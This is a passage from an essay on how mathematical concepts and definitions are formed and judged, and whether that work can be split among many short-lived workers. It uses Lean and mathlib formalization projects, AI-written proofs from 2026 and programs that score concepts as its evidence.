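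To avoid this, mathlib includes the open sets in the definition of a space with a distance, together with a proof that they agree with the distance. This is mathematically redundant, because the distance already determines the open sets. Someone who had seen only the theory of distance would have no reason to add them, because the need arises from how that theory interacts with the rest of the library. A short-lived worker would lack that kind of context.

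### Taking apart the ordered structures

One of mathlib's larger revisions concerned structures that combine algebra with an order. A commutative monoid has an operation like addition but need not allow subtraction. In an ordered commutative monoid, a ≤ b implies a + c ≤ b + c. Mathlib had a single definition for ordered commutative monoids, another for ordered groups, and more for the versions in which any two elements are comparable. With six kinds of algebraic structure and three kinds of order, this approach could lead to 18 definitions.

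The definitions that combined algebraic structure with an order were convenient to write but slowed Lean down. To find out whether something was a plain monoid, Lean also searched the ordered structures, and a search could fail only after trying every possibility. Yuyang Zhao split these definitions, so a user now assumes a commutative monoid, an order and a condition linking the two, and can replace the monoid with a group without changing the other assumptions. According to Baanen and colleagues, this cut the time Lean spent on such searches by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster.

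The mathematics stayed the same, and the old definitions had been a reasonable choice, but the practical trade-offs changed when the community moved to a new version of Lean. The new assumptions are longer, and the revision affected statements throughout the library that relied on the combined form. For simple renames, mathlib keeps the old name working for several months and warns anyone who uses it.

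Nobody can make such a change alone. Anyone may review a proposal, but one of about thirty maintainers has to approve it. Each maintainer knows some areas well, and together they cover the library. In the year before Baanen and colleagues wrote, experienced reviewers approved about a third of the accepted changes before a maintainer did. The decision still rests with people who have worked on the library for years, although they don't meet in one room or hold Bourbaki-style vetoes over a finished text.

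Moving mathlib to the new version of Lean was much easier to divide. A program produced rough translations, and volunteers then repaired about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day. Where a faithful translation was impossible, they left a note and continued. Of more than 5,000 such notes, about 1,500 remained in 2025. The volunteers could work file by file because they rarely had to decide what a concept should be.

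### Blueprints

Large formalization projects usually begin with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language with a graph of its definitions and lemmas. An arrow from one item to another means the second uses the first. Colours show which statements and proofs exist in Lean and which are ready to formalize.

A blueprint for the mutilated chessboard would have arrows from the definition of a square's colour to two lemmas, one about dominoes and one about the cut board, and from both lemmas to the theorem. Two volunteers could prove the lemmas at the same time, but only after somebody had written the definition.

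People who write blueprints usually know the entire argument. In 2024, Buzzard began formalizing a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor constructed the proof's route, taking into account Buzzard's advice about what would be easy or hard in Lean.

### Two projects on Scholze's mathematics

Perfectoid spaces are geometric objects that Peter Scholze introduced to move problems between very different number systems. In 2019 Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of these spaces. Their whole task was to state the definition, not to prove a major theorem about it.

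This still took many proofs. One step is to complete a ring by adding missing limits, much as the real numbers are built from the rationals. Multiplication is then extended to the completed ring by continuity. Mathlib's theorem about such extensions assumed that the old space sits inside the new one. But completion merges any two points that have the same neighbourhoods, so the old space may not sit inside the new one. Massot therefore weakened the assumption, requiring only that the old space's neighbourhoods come from those of the new one. Nobody saw the need for a better general definition until someone tried to build a particular object with the existing one.

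The Liquid Tensor Experiment tested definitions against a difficult theorem. In December 2020 Scholze asked for a formal proof of his theorem with Dustin Clausen that certain groups, which measure how objects fit together, are zero. He thought it might be his most important theorem and still had small doubts about the proof. Commelin led the project, later with Adam Topaz, and about a dozen others contributed.

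The team finished the central technical argument in about six months. The rest took another year, until July 2022, because it relied on a lot of general theory that was not yet in Lean. The team could often state what an object should do and leave its construction blank, so that one person could build the object while another used it.

Formalization also changed the proof. Clausen and Scholze had relied on a construction whose existence depends on difficult results from topology. Commelin noticed that the proof needed only some of this construction's properties, and found a simpler, explicit construction that has them. A worker asked to formalize the original construction without knowing how the rest of the proof used it would have had no reason to look for a simpler one.

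The experience also offers some support for the tree view. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the objects in the central argument in his head at once. Commelin told him that Lean always displayed the current goal, so he could formalize the argument while seeing only one or two steps ahead. Commelin spent months on the project, unlike a short-lived worker, but he could check the steps without holding the whole argument in mind.

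Lean could check the proof but not whether the formal definitions matched what Clausen and Scholze intended, so the team included examples that test whether the defined objects behave as mathematicians expect.

Similarly, a contributor who adds a definition to mathlib must also prove basic facts about it to show that it is usable, as Buzzard explains in his talk *On the ingredients for Fermat*. Programmers would call these facts an API, and they serve the same purpose as the interface in Parnas's modules. Buzzard says that people add definitions to mathlib because they need them for projects. When he gave the talk, mathlib had contained schemes for years but, as far as he knew, still had no definition of a curve over a field.

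### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic finished writing out the 1995 proof in Lean, ahead of Buzzard's project. People set some priorities but, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote 13 million lines, containing 29,511 theorems and many smaller lemmas. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project on Fermat's theorem for "regular" prime exponents.

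According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents failed at first, losing track of the project and no longer working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements, each described in ordinary language, and lets an agent choose what to prove next. Other agents usually checked a new statement before anyone worked on its proof, and caught several false ones.

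Agents working on one part could still misjudge how a statement fitted into the whole. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another noticed that its proof depended on Ribet's theorem, for which the plan allowed months. The second agent then found a shortcut that worked for Frey's curve but not for the lemma as stated.

This is strong evidence that many workers with limited memory can complete an enormous proof, but weaker evidence that they can find concepts, because the published proof already supplied the main ones. The agents had to express concepts in Lean, but they could choose versions that served this proof and little else. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), an AI-assisted audit, found that some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, while others use different definitions from the original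 papers. It found no mathematical error.

Anthropic says that the code does not yet meet mathlib's standards. It takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. But Buzzard told Anthropic that such formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon", so code that does not meet those standards may still be useful.

Buzzard's project continues. He explains on Xena that he had promised his funder more than a checked proof. He is still adding basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib and plans a document that will let people explore the modern proof, which Anthropic did not formalize.

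### The dispute over sphere packing

People disagreed earlier in 2026 about whether the purpose of formalization projects is to produce a finished proof. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and soon afterwards she and several colleagues did the same for 24 dimensions. Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started formalizing the eight-dimensional proof with her in early 2024.

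*The Sphere Packing Project*, from the Lean community, describes how the contributors divided the work. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Gareth Ma formalized the basic facts about packings in a way that supported everything the others built later. Seewoo Lee replaced the last step of Viazovska's proof with a more algebraic argument that looked easier to formalize. Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta decided how to represent the special function at the centre of the proof.

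In late 2025 the company Math, Inc. offered to try its AI system, Gauss, on the project. Gauss filled 30 gaps, including an integral that had held the team up for months. The company then stopped writing to the team until 30 January 2026, when its chief executive met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

Gauss had needed five days, starting from the team's code and blueprint. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Gauss had only the published paper for 24 dimensions. The company's *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) says that Gauss also shortened its own code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

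Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, objected to the secrecy and feared that the company would present the result as an achievement of AI alone. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he calls the formalization by itself "close to worthless", since nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. If the company declared the project done, people would have little incentive to clean up the code.

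Massot put this more harshly in a comment quoted by Bessis. He predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to work on less shiny projects. Hariharan's team had also planned for part of the work to become a student's thesis.

The company replied that it had not meant to hide anything. Poiroux said its staff had been excited and "didn't fully consider the consequences", and promised more care in future. The announcement credited the team, and the company agreed to help improve the code. By March, Avigad thought the Lean community was "cautiously optimistic". A month later, in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), now including Poiroux, called the verified proof a milestone, but they still had work to do.

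Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, calls most of that work canonization, which he describes as "taking a local, one-off formalization and turning it into library mathematics". This often changes the definitions and sometimes the theorem's statement. For example, a proof about one kind of function may need to become a general theorem that other projects can use.

The new definitions in the eight-dimensional code show that Gauss was far from doing this. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a discussion Hariharan (2026) opened, Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed any new definitions. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the team, thought people had written all the key ones. He asked another AI system to list Gauss's additions, and it found 161. Most of those he looked at were basic, such as a name for the complex numbers with positive real part. He found one, "cusp width",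 that came with a few supporting facts, but mathlib already had it in a more general form.

Birkbeck joked that an AI might not mind working without interfaces. A system that can unfold thousands of definitions quickly does have less need for short ones, but people who want to use or check the result still need short definitions. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) also argues for going ahead because formalizing hard papers now will create a stronger reason to build the missing library.

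Good definitions also make AI proofs quicker to trust. In July 2026, a colleague sent Buzzard a 1,076-line AI-written counterexample to an old question of Grothendieck's. Its statement used only concepts from mathlib, so Buzzard could trust what the words meant. He checked the statement and ran the proof in less than five minutes.

### AI systems as library designers

The most detailed test of AI library design from 2026 used Grothendieck's theorem that the cohomology of certain spaces is zero above their dimension. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) stated the theorem using only mathlib's definitions, so that the AI agent could not make it trivial by redefining its terms. They gave the agent a textbook proof, and it produced a complete formal proof in nine active days.

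Nugent then reviewed the roughly 5,000 lines as a possible library contribution. The agent had made 62 definitions, and Nugent thought only one was done properly. That one described how a closed part of a space sits inside the whole, and the agent had probably copied its interface from mathlib's version for open parts. One of the poor definitions just named the condition "n is less than the dimension". Another covered only sheaves of abelian groups, although the same idea works for sheaves of rings and in more general settings.

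The agent spent about two weeks responding to the review. It removed unnecessary assumptions where Nugent had pointed them out, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code, but rarely found other cases on its own. Nugent also asked for an interface to cohomology. The agent collected the facts in one file, which made the later proofs cleaner, but it added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a small set of properties from which the rest follow, much as Eilenberg and Steenrod did for homology. The agent did better when Nugent requested an interface for the dimension of a space, which is a simpler notion. The agent's definitions did not noticeably improve.

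One project, reviewed only by one of its authors, cannot establish what AI systems can do. The agent was originally meant to finish a proof, so it had little reason to plan for other uses, and stronger models have appeared since. But the pattern matches what Birkbeck saw in Gauss's code. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (August 2026) describes a more collaborative approach. Its authors used AI to build a library for their own research field, slowly enough for people to understand and trust the result. They rate the library below mathlib's standard, but say the work gave them new insight into the structure of their field.

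A short-lived worker could catch some of the agent's mistakes. Mathlib already has a program that flags assumptions a proof never uses, and a person could check whether a weaker assumption is enough for any given lemma. Choosing the right generality for a sheaf construction is harder, because the current proof works just as well with the narrow version.

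## Whether the worth of a definition can be judged piece by piece

Nugent approved only one of the 62 definitions that an AI agent wrote for Grothendieck's theorem. Workers in a tree of subquestions would have to make judgements like Nugent's all the time, because Christiano, in his case for search, assumes that they can recognize a good proposal even if none of them could have thought of it. Whether they can recognize a good definition depends on what makes it good and how much of the subject they have to know to judge it.

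### Fruitful definitions

Tappenden points out in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that mathematicians often treat finding the "right" definition as a research goal in itself. One mark of such a definition is that it is fruitful, meaning that results with significant consequences follow easily from it. A consequence can be significant because it helps explain why something is true. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually unspoken, that an approach will lead to further discoveries.

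Tappenden's main example comes from arithmetic with remainders. Modulo 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 2 is a square and 3 is not. The law of quadratic reciprocity states that if p and q are different odd primes, then p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In that case, exactly one is a square modulo the other. For example, 7 is a square modulo 3, but 3 is not a square modulo 7.

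The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 1 if n is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if n is not a square modulo p, and 0 if p divides n. With this symbol, the law of quadratic reciprocity can be written in one line as (p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)ᵏ, where k = (p − 1)(q − 1)/4. For 3 and 7, k is 3 and the product is −1. Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, and Dirichlet used a slightly more general symbol to reduce them to two.

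A sceptic could reply that the symbol only moves the cases into its own definition, and that one could unify milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, by inventing a word for anything that is either. Tappenden thinks the symbol is natural because mathematicians have studied it as a function in its own right. They have found, for instance, that the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. Modulo 7, both 3 and 5 have symbol −1, so their product should have symbol 1, and it does, because 15 leaves remainder 1, which is a square. One can also calculate the symbol without cases, by raising n to the power (p − 1)/2 and taking the remainder modulo p, with p − 1 counted as −1.

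A short-lived worker who knew some number theory could check both facts in a few minutes. They are good evidence that the definition isn't arbitrary, but they don't show how important it is. Its importance became clear as mathematicians looked for similar laws about higher powers. Gauss found that he needed numbers of the form a + b*i* for fourth powers, and in 1900 Hilbert put the most general reciprocity law on his list of central problems.

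Definitions that agree in one number system can also disagree when the system is extended. One can define a prime as a number that has no divisors except 1 and itself, or as a number that divides a product only when it divides one of the factors. For whole numbers above 1, the two definitions pick out the same primes. But among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The only divisors of 2 are ±1 and ±2, yet 2 divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. Number theorists now use "prime" for the second property and "irreducible" for the first. Someone who knew only whole numbers would have had little reason to prefer the second definition, and the first is simpler.

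Good judges can sometimes see further ahead. Gauss recognized how rich quadratic reciprocity was nearly a century before Hilbert's list, and Tappenden calls this instinct "astonishingly accurate". But Gauss had found eight proofs of the law, so this isn't evidence that someone could reach the same judgement after fifteen minutes.

### Five criteria for a good concept

Asvin G. calls a concept good to the extent that it increases the information gained for each unit of search effort, and lists five properties that contribute to this. They differ in how much a judge needs to know:

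| Property | Asvin G.'s example | Could a short-lived worker score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information per step | With coordinates, solving one system of equations finds every point where two curves meet | Yes, by comparing the work needed with and without the concept |
| Breadth | Positional notation helps with all arithmetic | Partly, by trying known problems that someone else has chosen |
| Decomposability | Germ theory lets doctors ask separately whether a bacterium is present and whether a drug kills it | Yes, once someone has proposed the parts |
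| Generativity | Graphs led people to ask how many colours a network needs | Hardly, because new questions are easy to count but their value depends on later answers |
| Transfer | V − E + F connects counting with the shapes of surfaces | Only if the other field already exists and the worker knows about it |

The last two rows are the hardest for the tree view. Nobody could have credited Euler's formula with connecting two fields before topology existed. A model trained on the whole literature would notice connections between existing fields better than most people, but it would have the same difficulty with fields that don't exist yet.

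### Programs that score their own concepts

Programmers have tried to write rules for judging concepts since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM, finished in 1976, started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets. It had 243 rules, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). AM scored each possible task by the reasons for doing it, and did the highest-scoring one next.

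Some rules raised or lowered a concept's score, for example by rewarding a concept that AM had reached in several ways. Others suggested what to try, such as looking at the inputs for which a function gives extreme results. When AM applied this rule to the number of divisors, it found the primes, which have very few, and numbers such as 12, which has more divisors than any smaller number. Ramanujan had studied numbers of the second kind, but Lenat had not known about them.

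Critics asked how much of this was Lenat's doing. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published description did not match the program, and that some rules looked as if Lenat had written them for a particular discovery. A user could also steer AM while it ran. Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded in the same year that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it represented concepts. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are too. Deleting the condition on first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produced sensible mathematics, so AM's rules could find it relatively easily. The rules became less useful as AM moved further from its starting concepts.

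The program HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues developed in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, made new concepts from old ones using a small set of general rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues list five of its measures of how interesting a concept is. A concept scores well for having few inputs, taking few steps to construct, applying to many examples, sorting the examples in an unusual way or appearing in many later concepts.

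HR invented the refactorable number, a number divisible by the number of its divisors, although two mathematicians had already defined the concept under another name in 1990. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. HR's measures can barely distinguish refactorable numbers from primes. Both concepts take a single number as input, and both are two or three steps away from the notion of a divisor. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, eight are prime and six are refactorable. Yet much of number theory relies on primes, while refactorable numbers are a curiosity. Counting the later concepts built on each could separate the two, but only after somebody had developed enough of the theory.

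### Learning what counts as interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn the measure of interest instead of writing it by hand. In their environment, FERMAT, a program builds a theory by making definitions and conjectures, and uses an automatic prover to settle the conjectures. A language model writes short scoring programs that estimate how interesting each concept is. The system tests these scoring programs, then prompts the model with some of the best to write new versions.

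A scoring program does well if it leads to concepts and statements that people already consider worthwhile. For number theory, the list has 180 items from an introductory textbook. There is a similar list of 67 items for a finite field with 27 elements. The average numbers of items rediscovered in a one-minute run were:

| How concepts are scored | Numbers, starting from zero and "add one" | Numbers, starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
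|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's five measures, weighted equally | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| HR's preference for few steps, alone | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, without revision | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Repeated revision | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Repeated revision with a library of named parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

With the revised programs, runs that started from zero and "add one" reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. Runs that started from basic arithmetic also reached powers and primes. But by the time a run reached primes, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it had trouble doing anything useful with them. The scoring programs also scored equality too highly, which produced many empty statements.

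The library of named parts, which the language model could reuse in new scoring programs, often sped up progress at first, but later the model kept returning to the same parts and produced less variety. Something similar could happen in a tree of workers that adopted definitions too early.

These experiments give some reason to think the work of scoring can be split up, since each scoring program is a short calculation on one concept and the theory so far. They are much less informative about new mathematics, because concepts are judged against a list from a textbook. A concept missing from the list gets no credit, even if it is better than the ones on it. The researchers also developed separate scoring programs for each starting point, so the results don't show that a measure learned in one field would work in another.

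### Tests of research judgement

The closest recent tests of judgement concern research ideas instead of definitions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. They then tested whether other models could tell which of two proposals the researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert.

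With only 92 pairs, the results are imprecise. Someone guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100, so even the best model's score was at the edge of what luck could explain. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

The human results matter more for the question of splitting. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had dropped the judgements that the researchers were less sure of. It reached 77% only for pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading a proposal. If the task were split into a tree of subquestions, two workers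 on separate branches would not discuss such disagreements unless someone arranged it.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. If the reader is right, the test is fairly good evidence of what people can do when they work only briefly on a problem, but poor evidence of what experts can do. It also isn't direct evidence about mathematics, where a judge can at least check whether a proposed definition makes a proof work.

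Models do much better when they can test their choices and get a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate agent wrote the code and reported the results, so the model could learn from each experiment before planning the next. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). However, the problems were fixed in advance, so the models did not have to judge which ones were worth solving.

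Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and judged more than 90,000 of their proposals by comparing them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This method doesn't rely on expert opinion, but it rewards predicting what a field will do next, which can differ from what the field ought to do. Cayley's 1854 abstract definition of a group would have done badly on such a test, because other mathematicians made little use of it for years.

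### What shortening can measure

A program can avoid these disagreements by counting symbols. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, solves small programming tasks and then looks for code that recurs in its solutions. It names a piece of code if doing so reduces the total length of the solutions and the library of named pieces. It can then use the named piece as a single step in later tasks, so in Asvin G.'s terms it has added an explicit concept.

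For example, the colour of a chessboard square can be written as "(r + c) mod 2", the remainder when row plus column is divided by 2. This expression has five symbols, ignoring brackets. Writing "colour r c" takes three, but the definition "colour r c = (r + c) mod 2" takes another nine.

| Uses of the expression | Symbols without the name | Symbols with the name, including its definition |
|---|---|---|
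| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 |
| 100 | 500 | 309 |

From the fifth use on, the name saves at least as much text as its definition adds. DreamCoder's measure is more elaborate but involves the same trade-off. This is the easiest kind of judging to divide among workers, because each can count the text saved in one proof without understanding the other proofs, and then someone only has to add up the results.

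However, an expression can only be counted if it already appears. Someone who has tried a thousand arrangements of dominoes has a thousand lists of positions, and none of them contains "row plus column". We can shorten proofs by naming colour once a few of them use it, but the difficult part of the puzzle is thinking of the first such proof.

Counting symbols can also favor the wrong definition. The agent that Nugent reviewed had named the condition "n is less than the dimension". Such a name could save space in a long enough file without helping anyone understand the theorem. If all the theorems are about whole numbers, the simpler definition of a prime would probably score better, although the other one is more useful in larger number systems.

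Asvin G. makes a similar objection to judging concepts by how well they compress what is already known. Gauss noticed that the proportion of primes near a large number X is roughly 1/ln X (about one in 14 near a million), which is a very short summary of a long table of primes. The Riemann zeta function, which encodes the primes in a function of complex numbers, did more than summarize the table. It let people ask questions that would be very awkward to state in terms of primes alone.

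Asvin G. sees three possible routes to machines that create explicit concepts, all still research programmes. The first would apply DreamCoder's approach to proofs, turning recurring patterns into definitions. The second would look inside a neural network trained on proofs for patterns it has learned, and put them into words. This could find a useful notion that no proof mentions, though someone would still have to judge it. The third and most ambitious would design whole frameworks, as Grothendieck did with schemes, and evaluate them by how much mathematics they make possible.

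The value of a framework may take a long time to appear. Aschieri, in *What Is Creativity?*, argues that training models to solve particular problems therefore gives them little reason to build one, since thousands of steps spent on definitions bring no reward until a problem is solved. This is too strong if the definitions help solve the same problem, because the final reward can then be credited to the earlier steps. The argument works better for definitions that mainly help with other problems, years later. Aschieri's example is linear algebra. Hermann Grassmann published many of its central ideas in 1844, but mathematicians ignored them for decades, and Giuseppe Peano gave the modern definition of a vector space only in 1888. Someone judging Grassmann's ideas in 1844 by how many symbols they saved could have counted the shorter arguments about linear equations, but not the savings in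 subjects that did not exist yet.

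## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about the need for new concepts

If people can solve hard problems without new definitions, it matters less that they find definitions hard to judge. Timothy Gowers's 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* gives a reason to expect this in some fields. Gowers contrasted theory-builders, who solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better, with mathematicians who want understanding mainly to solve problems. He thought theory-builders undervalued subjects such as combinatorics because they looked for the ideas in definitions and grand theorems. The main ideas in combinatorics are often techniques that people carry from one problem to the next.

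Random choice is one such technique. It can show that 100 people, any two of whom are either friends or strangers, need not include ten mutual friends or ten mutual strangers. If a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends or strangers, a group of ten, which contains 45 pairs, has a 1 in 2⁴⁴ chance (about 1 in 17.6 trillion) of being all mutual friends or all mutual strangers. There are only about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, so the average number of groups like this is slightly below 1, and some outcome of the tosses must have none.

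Paul Erdős published this argument in 1947. He defined nothing new, but other people working on the problem had not thought of tossing coins. Someone who counted only the new definitions in his proof would miss its main idea, and could make the same mistake with a proof by an AI system.

### First Proof and the overhang

By Daniel Litt's count, AI systems solved six to eight of the ten First Proof questions, usually without new terms. Bessis reports details that make this score less impressive. Two of the questions already had solutions in the literature, which most of the models could use. OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct, and only one credible solution came with a formal proof. Doing without new terms also made the proofs harder to follow. Litt found many correct solutions extremely hard to check because their main ideas were often completely unclear.

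Bessis uses "the Overhang" to mean everything that would follow from connecting things mathematicians have already written. For example, one mathematician might state a problem, another might invent a concept for some other purpose, and a third might notice that the concept solves the problem. If the Overhang is as large as Bessis expects, models trained on the whole literature could solve many famous problems before anyone needed a new concept.

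This would make new concepts less urgent but still necessary, because earlier mathematicians created the overhang by building concepts. Bessis adds that whoever makes a connection usually introduces new concepts and problems, which give later mathematicians more to connect. A model that makes connections without introducing concepts or problems would use up the overhang and add little to it.

### Ten thousand agents and a known strategy

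The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning develop a singularity in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 autonomous agents that found such a singularity. A smooth outside force drives the fluid in their solution. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated with one another and took 88 hours.

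If all the agents worked the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, more than three times as many as the third level of Ought's imagined tree. But they had little else in common with the workers in that tree, who get fifteen minutes each. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the agents wrote 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. They averaged 30 million each, far more than anyone could write in fifteen minutes. We also can't tell from these totals whether a few agents did most of the important thinking, a difficulty John Wentworth raised about large organizations.

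OpenAI started work on the problem on 1 September, after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. Even so, the rumour itself was useful because it suggested that the problem was within reach.

Alpöge and Buckmaster were themselves extending a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) explains how it works in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. One starts with a smooth flow and the force that produces it, then adds finer and finer ripples in stages. Each new set of ripples has to satisfy the equations almost exactly, so that the force needs only a tiny correction. In a post on the same work, Tao (2026) adds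 that the slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect the slower parts.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the flow can become singular while the force stays smooth. Suppose stage *k* adds ripples of height 1/2ᵏ that are 4ᵏ times as fine as the original flow. The heights never add up to more than 1, but the slopes are about 2ᵏ, which is over 1,000 by the tenth stage and grows without limit. The force stays smooth if its own ripples shrink faster than any power of 4ᵏ grows.

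With this strategy, Alpöge and Buckmaster had produced singularities in three simpler sets of equations. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that extending the work to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible. The hardest conceptual step had therefore probably been taken before OpenAI's agents began.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this approach too as one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats a pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to this flow. Neither result suggests that Navier–Stokes needed a new theory.

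### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In the spring of 2026, Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later with two million lines of Lean that nobody could read, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. In November, Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean community confirmed it the next day.

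The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It implies bounds on sums over primes. One such sum, for a number y, has a term log p × (y/n − 1) for each prime p and each power n of p up to y, including p itself. Subtracting y log y from this sum and adding 1.5772y gives 1.861 when y = 10. If the hypothesis is true, the result is always within about 0.046√y of 1.838, a margin of about 0.146 when y = 10.

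A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like y to the power 0.6, which eventually exceeds any multiple of √y. The wave would rise as well as fall, so an upper bound is enough to rule it out. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the hard part of the proof is an upper bound on combinations of sums like this one. The bound holds on long stretches, such as from ten thousand to a million, and such stretches occur among arbitrarily large numbers. The hypothesis then follows from the bound by well-understood analysis.

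The idea behind the bound comes from finite fields, where Weil's limit on the number of points on a curve is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such limits, using a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point. For example, if a polynomial of degree 60 has a triple zero at each of N points, N is at most 20. At a repeated zero, the polynomial's derivative is also zero. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to do anything similar with them.

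In October, OpenAI had released an argument about Siegel zeros, which are possible zeros very close to 1 of relatives of the zeta function and would violate the Riemann hypothesis for those functions. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) responded to work on these zeros by inviting people to use AI to understand such arguments better. Alpöge saw OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros that method uses, and wanted to add them.

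He first studied a simpler setting, which led him and Claude to theta lifts, an established way to turn one automorphic form into another. Automorphic forms generalize the modular forms that Wiles used. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to handle primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge said this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most.

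Alpöge chose the analogy and the setting, while Claude supplied much of the technical argument. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof needs, and that he released the proof before he understood much of the surrounding mathematics. This is a problem for the one-mind view, since no person had the whole proof in mind when it appeared. It doesn't support the tree view either, because Alpöge and the model worked on the argument for about six weeks, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He wrote his account within days of finishing, with a timeline Claude put together, so later accounts may divide the credit differently.

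### What the shorter version reveals

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked both versions and describes the shorter one as a rewrite of the original with exactly the same theorem statements (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

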